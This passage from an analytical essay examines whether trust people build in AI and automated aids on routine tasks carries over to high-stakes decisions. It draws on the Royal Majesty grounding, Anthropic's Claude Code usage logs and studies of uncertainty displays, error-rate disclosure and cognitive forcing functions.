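Professionals sometimes resist an algorithm even when making real decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* examined transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the government should intervene in a family. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low risk scores. When a score conflicted with their own judgement, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score.

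This study was observational, so it does not show whether the caseworkers were right to resist. But they had specific grounds to resist, because they knew things about the families that the score left out. An official has less of this advantage over a language model that can read every document in the file.

### Whether expertise limits carry-over

The main studies differ in how close they come to testing carry-over among professionals.

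| Participants | Could they judge the advice themselves? | Earlier experience with the aid | Real consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists rating mammograms | Yes, from the image | Ten correct suggestions on the same task | No |
| AI-trained physicians | Yes, from medical knowledge | AI training | No, assessors graded their answers |
| Police officers | Partly, from experience | None, as the system was a mock-up | No |
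| Participants evaluating teachers | Yes, from conflicting evidence | None | No |
| Cadets and the public identifying aircraft | Yes in easier rounds, not always in harder ones | Earlier rounds of the same task | No |

In the mammogram experiment, the AI built up a track record before it began giving wrong advice, but the task never changed. These studies therefore answer only part of the objection. They show that experts sometimes follow wrong advice in their own field and that subject expertise makes this less likely, but not whether experts carry over less trust than other people when the task is new to the AI.

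Expertise may also protect an official less than it protects a radiologist. A radiologist has read many mammograms and can often learn from later tests which patients had cancer. An official may know treaty law well but gets little such feedback on irreversible agreements. She could notice that an AI has misread a clause but be unable to judge its forecast that the other government will comply for 30 years.

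The official's expertise could even increase carry-over. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, people used an AI's answers about familiar pictures to decide whether to accept its answers about unfamiliar ones. If the official checks the AI's legal analysis and finds it excellent, she may be more willing to accept its forecast, which she can't check. The better she knows the law, the more convincing that evidence will seem, although it shows little about whether the AI can predict what governments will do.

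## Accidents, usage logs and other records of real use

The professionals in most of these experiments faced no consequences if the aid was wrong. Accident reports and usage logs show how people rely on automated systems outside experiments.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next night it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), attributes the error in the ship's position to a loose cable.

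The autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the antenna separated and the receiver lost its satellite signal. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The autopilot could not recognize the change and kept steering as if the positions were accurate, while the wind and sea pushed the ship west. Nobody noticed for about 33 and a half hours. (NTSB says more than 34, apparently counting from departure.)

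The officers had several ways to discover the error.

| Check | What happened | What a proper check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPS screen | Officers copied the coordinates but missed the letters | The receiver had lost its satellites |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Officers did not compare it systematically with GPS | A growing gap between the two positions |
| Depth alarm | Nobody raised it from 0 metres, the setting for harbours | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
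| Buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane | The chief officer identified it by radar alone | It was probably a different buoy |
| Next buoy in the lane | The second officer didn't see it but told the master he had | The ship might not be in the lane |
| Radar | The second officer used a range of 6 miles | Nantucket, if he had chosen 12 miles |
| Lookouts | They reported red lights and then blue and white water, and the second officer took no action | The ship was near land and shoals |

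Two further checks only appeared to be independent. The master had his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading, so they agreed. An official who asks an AI system to confirm its own summary may make a similar mistake.

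The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course by 17:00. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C receiver was faulty, and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. People's accounts of how carefully they checked may therefore be unreliable, even under oath.

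### What the officers had learned from experience

The NTSB suggests that the officers may have stopped using two independent sources because GPS had proved reliable for three and a half years, although the ship had been in service for only three. This could explain the behaviour of the chief officer, who had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on board, but not that of the second officer, who had joined less than six weeks earlier and missed the clearest warnings. He had trained with the navigator and the chief officer for three weeks, so he may have learned their habits without sharing their experience of GPS. In the government office, a new official who learns the job from colleagues who check 20 of 200 summaries might also check 20, although she has seen no evidence that this is enough.

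The ship's GPS signal sometimes became unreliable for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump and usually set off the position alarm. The cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995 to reduce the problem, and the crew complained much less afterwards. The officers knew that GPS could fail, but they had learned to expect a loud warning when it did.

The NTSB concludes that the crew relied on the alarm instead of reading the GPS screen, a pattern that researchers Wiener and Curry call "primary/backup inversion". It describes a similar pattern in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet in Michigan, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position of the wing flaps. People can also learn to watch for the wrong thing after seeing a system fail. For example, an official who has caught an AI system inventing quotations may check every quotation and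 still miss that it left out a clause.

The grounding is mainly evidence of complacency, not carry-over, because GPS did the same job throughout the voyage. But the stakes rose during the voyage, since a position error of several miles matters much more near Nantucket's shoals than in the open ocean. The officers still did not check more carefully as they approached land. One reason may be that the electronic map showed the ship in a safe lane. They were relying on the faulty system to judge how much danger they were in. An official would be in the same position if she relied on an AI's summary to judge whether the government could later leave an agreement.

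Overreliance was only one of the causes the NTSB identified, along with poor training, the design of the equipment and the procedures for using it. A receiver with a continuous alarm would have alerted even complacent officers within an hour of leaving port.

### Why accidents and court cases cannot give a rate

The report on the Royal Majesty shows that experienced officers can ignore many warnings, but it doesn't show how common this is, or whether crews with longer experience do it more often, because investigators study the voyages that go wrong. If a ship that loses its GPS signal runs aground only when its officers skip the cross-checks, every such accident will involve officers who skipped them, whether 1% of crews do so or 90%.

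To estimate a rate, researchers would need records of uneventful voyages. The Royal Majesty carried a device that logged its course from GPS data. After the signal failed, the device recorded only two headings, 197° and 0°, while the ship was heading about 336°. Similar logs from other voyages might show how often the signal failed without causing an accident. Researchers could compare those logs with the officers' own records to see how often anybody noticed a failure.

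Driver-assistance systems could provide more direct evidence of carry-over. Suppose a driver lets a car steer itself on motorways for months, then on a road with crossing traffic, where its designers never intended the system to be used. Investigators could not attribute a crash there to the driver's motorway experience without knowing how often the driver had used the system before and how often new owners took the same risk.

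Court cases over invented citations clearly show that a lawyer relied on wrong output, because anyone can check whether a cited judgment exists. But they show that trust carried over only if the record also establishes that the lawyer had used the system for other work, such as drafting letters, and had found it reliable. A court can decide that a lawyer failed to check a citation without examining that history. If the lawyer was using the system for the first time, the mistake came from prior belief or haste rather than experience.

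A lawyer's own account of earlier AI use also needs confirmation, because the lawyer can make the reliance seem more reasonable by claiming a long good record, or more innocent by claiming inexperience. A sincere report of trouble-free use may mean only that nobody looked up the earlier citations. These cases are known only because an opponent or a judge discovered the errors, so they can't show how often lawyers check AI output and remove errors before filing.

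### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Usage logs avoid part of this problem because they include ordinary sessions as well as failures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, it asked for permission before each action by default, but users could approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in more than 40%.

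Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) This makes the first trend look less like growing complacency, and Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers who review each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

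This could be sensible. Programmers can test the finished code, so approving every small step may add little. The government office might similarly stop checking every sentence of a draft reply and read the whole letter before sending it. The Decoder, a news site, is less impressed, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The interruption rate is also an imperfect measure of supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share is the same for new and experienced users, new users correct or inform the agent in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. The logs don't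 show how many serious mistakes users miss.

Longer turns could also raise the rate. If experienced users give the agent tasks that take twice as long, their 9% of turns is equivalent to about 4.5% for the same working time, slightly less than the newcomers' rate. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which require more human input.

Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from new users. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second continue to 750 sessions, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. This survivor effect could produce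 the whole increase that the study found.

Anthropic could test this by comparing the early and later sessions of only those people who reached 750 sessions. It can link a user's sessions in Claude Code, but the published curves don't show how much of the change occurred within individuals. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, fewer than two per person on average, so it can describe how people use the product overall but not how individual users change.

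People may supervise a system less because it has improved rather than because they have become complacent. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This drop may have been appropriate because the agent needed less help, but the average can't show whether people intervened when they should have.

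A separate sample covers companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. Humans seemed to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A task's complexity doesn't determine its stakes, so the lower figure doesn't show that users were careless about stakes. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the finished work elsewhere.

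### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that manual review can become habitual.

Whether a 97% approval rate is too high depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A careful user might refuse that one and two others that seem doubtful, while a careless user might refuse three harmless requests and approve the harmful one. Both approve 97%, but only the careful user prevents harm. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which requests were harmful, or plant harmful ones in a safe test environment.

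Anthropic uses the figure to support a new default, auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The company also benefits if its agent takes less effort to use. The new default makes later logs harder to interpret, because turning on automatic approval was some evidence of trust when users had to do it themselves, but using a similar mode that is on by default may only mean that they haven't changed a setting.

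### Conversations in which people hand over judgement

Coding logs provide little evidence about advice on personal or political decisions, which people can't test by running code. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They used language models to find conversations in which people might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that should depend on their own values.

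Severe cases of each of the three problems were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For handing over decisions to count as severe, a user had to outsource many decisions and actions across different areas of life, which is close to wholesale generalization of trust. In one group of such conversations, people sought and accepted detailed instructions on medical treatment, money, parenting and legal matters.

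The low rate is only partly reassuring, because Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately and did not track users between them. Someone who asks about a contract on Monday, a medicine on Wednesday and a divorce on Friday will probably start three conversations. Each may look like an ordinary request for advice, even if the person follows all of it without checking. The study could therefore have missed the most relevant kind of carry-over.

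They also rated conversations as mild, moderate or severe. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% on health, but less than 1% on software development. The difference suggests that most people keep using their own judgement when they use the chatbot for technical work, but it doesn't show whether the same people do so when they ask about their health.

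People who handed over decisions or moral judgements to the chatbot mostly did so about as much throughout a conversation. For example, someone might ask it to write one message to a partner, then return for the next. A substantial number of conversations about decisions did escalate, however. This is some evidence that people don't move quickly from handing over small decisions to handing over large ones, but a conversation may last only an hour, so it can't show whether they do so over several months.

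Few of these conversations show what happened afterwards. The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million, that people had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. Some regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so, and others may never realize the advice was bad.

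The language model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human rating was "severe". The comparison between subjects is therefore more informative than the exact rates.

### Whether the same people move from routine to serious requests

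Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly from around June 2025. People were discussing personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

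People may have become more comfortable asking for advice as they used the chatbot more, which would be close to carry-over. Alternatively, different people may have begun submitting ratings. As models improve, fewer users may complain about basic failures, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the rated sample even if their number stayed the same. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

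The company would not have learned of the problem from the ratings. Users rated moderate and severe cases more favourably than the average conversation. They gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. User satisfaction is therefore not good evidence that a chatbot gave sound advice or left the decision to the user.

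Data on OpenAI's ChatGPT come closer to showing whether existing users change how they use a chatbot. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% of the total. Most of this change occurred within groups of users who had joined at about the same time, so new users with different habits were not the main cause.

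This makes it more likely that existing users changed their behaviour, but it doesn't prove that individuals moved from work to personal requests. Among people who joined at the same time, those who used ChatGPT only for work might have left, while those who used it at home stayed and sent more messages. A move away from work also doesn't necessarily mean higher stakes, since a person may go from drafting contracts to asking for recipes.

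Topic categories are also too broad to measure stakes. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of messages. A question about a football score and one about a drug's side effects would both count as seeking information. Practical guidance, at 29% of messages, includes tutoring, which makes up about 10% of all messages.

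Suppose that serious requests rise from 5% to 10% of all requests to an AI adviser. Existing users might have doubled their share of serious requests. Alternatively, their share might still be 5%, while newcomers now make half of all requests and 15% of the newcomers' requests are serious. Only the first explanation would be consistent with trust carrying over from routine use, and researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a better model, a news story about AI advice, or a sudden illness in the family.

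An office could find out more by giving a random half of its departments access to an AI system in January and the rest in July. In August it could compare how often each group asked the system about important decisions. If the departments with longer experience asked more often, the extra months of use would be a likely cause. The office would still need to record whether officials checked the answers or simply followed them.

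### What company records leave out

Most of the evidence on AI use in these studies comes from the companies that sell the systems. The companies choose what to measure and publish, and Anthropic used its own models for much of the classification. Outsiders usually can't inspect the conversations, partly because of users' privacy. Anthropic acknowledges that a few AI companies hold most of the data and often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than those of independent researchers. Public collections of conversations are easier to study but contain more casual use.

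The logs also seldom show whether advice was right or whether anyone followed it. If an official asks about an agreement and closes the window, she may have accepted the recommendation, rejected it or taken it to a lawyer. A later message might show which, but she may never send one. Even the trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, which contacted people afterwards, relied only on their own reports.

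In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of its usage data. With similar access, researchers could follow consenting users from their first routine requests to their first high-stakes ones, ask them what they did with the advice, and have specialists judge whether the advice was sound.

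## Trials of ways to keep trust tied to the task

Bootstrapping trust would be safer if officials could rely on an AI system for summaries without that experience affecting how they treat its advice on an agreement. Researchers have tried to make trust more accurate with training, stated error rates, displays of uncertainty, and procedures that make people think first. Most of these trials measured overreliance on a single task, so they seldom show whether a method limits carry-over.

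### Lower trust and better discrimination

A method can reduce overreliance by making people accept less advice of every kind, or by helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose the office's system gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64 of 80 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 points |
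| General warning | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 points |
| Signal that helps officials spot errors | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 points |

The warning and the signal prevent the same number of mistakes, but the warning also makes officials reject 32 pieces of good advice. The two would look equally effective in a trial that counted only the wrong advice people accepted. Researchers therefore often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes.

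General caution can still be worthwhile. If accepting right advice gains one unit and rejecting advice neither gains nor loses anything, the warning is better than no intervention when accepting wrong advice loses more than four units. If it loses 999 units, as in the example agreement, officials should reject all advice, even with the signal, because 6% of the advice they accept would still be wrong.

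### Training with planted failures

People who have seen an aid fail may expect it to fail again and check it more. Bahner and colleagues tested this in the life-support simulation. During one group's hour of practice, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told participants how many faults they had noticed. The other group received only a warning that the aid might fail.

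In the test that followed, people who had experienced failures in training opened 19 readings a minute while no alarm was showing, compared with 14 in the other group. The first time the aid missed a fault, 18% of them failed to catch it in time, compared with 80% of the other group. The second time, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the other group seems to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the first group had from training. Each group had only about ten people, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference at the first missed fault.

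The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses, which the training had not covered. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but looked no harder for faults while the alarm was silent.

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. If the office planted mistakes in summaries, officials would probably check summaries more carefully, but these results give little reason to expect them to do the same with advice on agreements. To plant realistic mistakes in that advice, a trainer would have to know how it tends to go wrong, and nobody knows that about a task the system has never done. The training also takes staff time. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

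### Telling users how often a system fails

Telling people an aid's error rate is quicker than staging failures. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people at a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It classified 83% of the images correctly throughout, but the researchers changed how readily it raised an alarm. On the low setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. On the high setting, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told only one group the false-alarm rate.

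Informed participants trusted the aid more. They were about equally ready to report a mine on both of the aid's settings, while uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid was set to do so. Knowing the rate did not make people significantly better at telling images with mines from images without them. It isn't clear that the extra trust was warranted, since participants correctly judged 84% of images in their second block without the aid and 81% to 82% with it.

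An error rate is also easy to misread. The printed instructions told participants to expect false alarms on 24% of trials, but the aid raised them on 24% of the images without a mine, which is 12% of all images. Users most need to know how often a box contains a mine. On the high setting, the aid drew 57 boxes per 100 images, and 45 of them (79%) contained a mine. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, fewer than 4% of the boxes would contain one. A reliability figure can therefore mislead people when the mix of cases changes, even if the aid and the task stay the same.

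Another option is to tell users about a system's weaknesses. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. They told one group beforehand that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the AI's answer. The match between trust in individual assessments and the AI's performance differed between this group and one given minimal information, but only on some of the six measures of performance. It made no difference whether the introductory examples showed confident or unconfident assessments.

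Ventura and colleagues found no sign that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because participants did not learn which assessments were right. Officials who seldom check a system's output also rarely learn whether it was right.

The usual notice that an AI can make mistakes doesn't include how often it makes them. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a theoretical model of how people learn from checking AI, implies that such a notice has a small effect that fades as users see the AI being right. If so, it would help least with officials who have seen the AI be right for the longest. Showing people the AI's record may not help either. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several interface designs, reports that people who saw a visualization of an AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

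### Figures for each task and the need for scored cases

An overall error rate could encourage users to trust a system equally in every area, so Biswas and colleagues proposed showing users how reliable it is in each one. The office's system could display 95% beside summaries and 75% beside draft replies. Direct trials of such figures seem to be rare. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one by Cabrera and colleagues, who described an AI's patterns of failure to users in three domains and measured how well users detected errors and whether they relied on the AI appropriately. Such descriptions can cover only failures that someone has already found.

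An accuracy figure for a task requires scored cases of that task. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points, the office would need about 140 scored cases. If it considers two irreversible agreements a year, collecting 140 cases would take 70 years. The office could score each agreement only once its consequences were known, and it would never see what would have happened under the agreements it declined.

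Scoring is also harder for advice than for sonar images. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that open-ended advice often has no agreed right answer. They propose judging it by outcomes, such as whether users achieved their goals, but the outcomes of an irreversible agreement may take decades to appear.

The only accurate label for advice on agreements would therefore be "not tested". This would at least stop the supplier from displaying the 95% beside that advice. Officials might treat the label as a reason for caution, or they might assume a figure close to the other two. An experimenter could easily test which they do.

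Software can sometimes detect that a case is unfamiliar without having the right answer. The skin-lesion AI in Ventura and colleagues' experiment displayed a reliability score based on comparing how it processed each image with how it processed similar training images. A low score was a warning to be cautious, even if the AI's assessment looked decisive. All the participants saw this score, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The AI can also be right about an unfamiliar case.

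### Uncertainty displayed by language models

A language model can attach a confidence score to any answer, even on a task where nobody has graded its answers. The score is useful only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong, and checking this for advice on agreements would still require graded cases.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of displaying uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display, and the others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or highlighted uncertain words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept the answer.

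| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays clearly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting uncertain words raised trust in right and wrong answers alike, and people accepted about six percentage points more of each. The single score seems to have made people worse at telling them apart, but that could be chance. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

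Scoring each step had a different drawback, which was that people checked outside sources less often. Those who saw the scores opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants judged the answer from the display and no longer felt a need for outside sources. Relying on the display is risky if the model expresses high confidence in wrong answers, as the researchers say current models often do. Models newer than GPT-4o-mini may report their uncertainty more accurately, but people could also check their answers less.

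Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found a possible reason for this. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate.

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose five times too high. People still rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.78 for right ones. Showing confidence as a label produced slightly more trust than showing it as a percentage, by 0.13 standard deviations. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the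 type of display no longer mattered.

The experiment was a better test of how displays affect impressions than of whether they help people spot errors. High and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the displays gave participants no real information about which answers were wrong. The comparisons between displays also averaged over high and low confidence, so if a label raised trust at high confidence and lowered it at low confidence, the two effects could have cancelled out.

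The subject affected trust more than the display did. Before the answer was revealed, people trusted medical answers 0.25 standard deviations less than gardening answers. This is some evidence that people are cautious about a high-stakes subject, but participants had not used the chatbot before, so they had no earned trust to carry over.

### Making a judgement before seeing the advice

Some methods don't require a reliability figure. An official could write down her own view of the agreement before the AI shows its recommendation. If the two differ, she has to explain the difference. Researchers call procedures that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice "cognitive forcing functions". According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

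Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied forcing functions to AI advice in 2021 and found that these reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. People tended to find the most effective procedures the most frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Engaging with AI* reports a better result with a related method, in which the AI asked users questions about its suggestion. Users became more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones.

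These trials seem to have tested people on the kind of decision they were already making, not on a new task after long routine use. Most also involved single decisions, while an official would probably discuss the agreement with the AI at length. A view she writes down after an hour of that conversation is no longer independent of the AI's.

The value of an independent judgement depends on how much the official knows. Suppose there are two options, she is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 35% of cases, and those cases will include 80% of the AI's mistakes, so sending only the disagreements to a specialist would be an efficient check. If the question is so new that she can only guess, they will disagree in half of cases, and those will include only half of the AI's mistakes, which is no better than picking half the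 cases at random.

A second official could help, but only if he also writes down his view before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second official who has already read the recommendation may repeat its mistake.

Asking for two written opinions on each of 200 summaries a month would be impractical, but it is little extra work for an agreement that the government cannot later leave. The office could require two opinions for every such agreement. Officials would then not have to notice, in the middle of routine work, that a request needs more care than usual.
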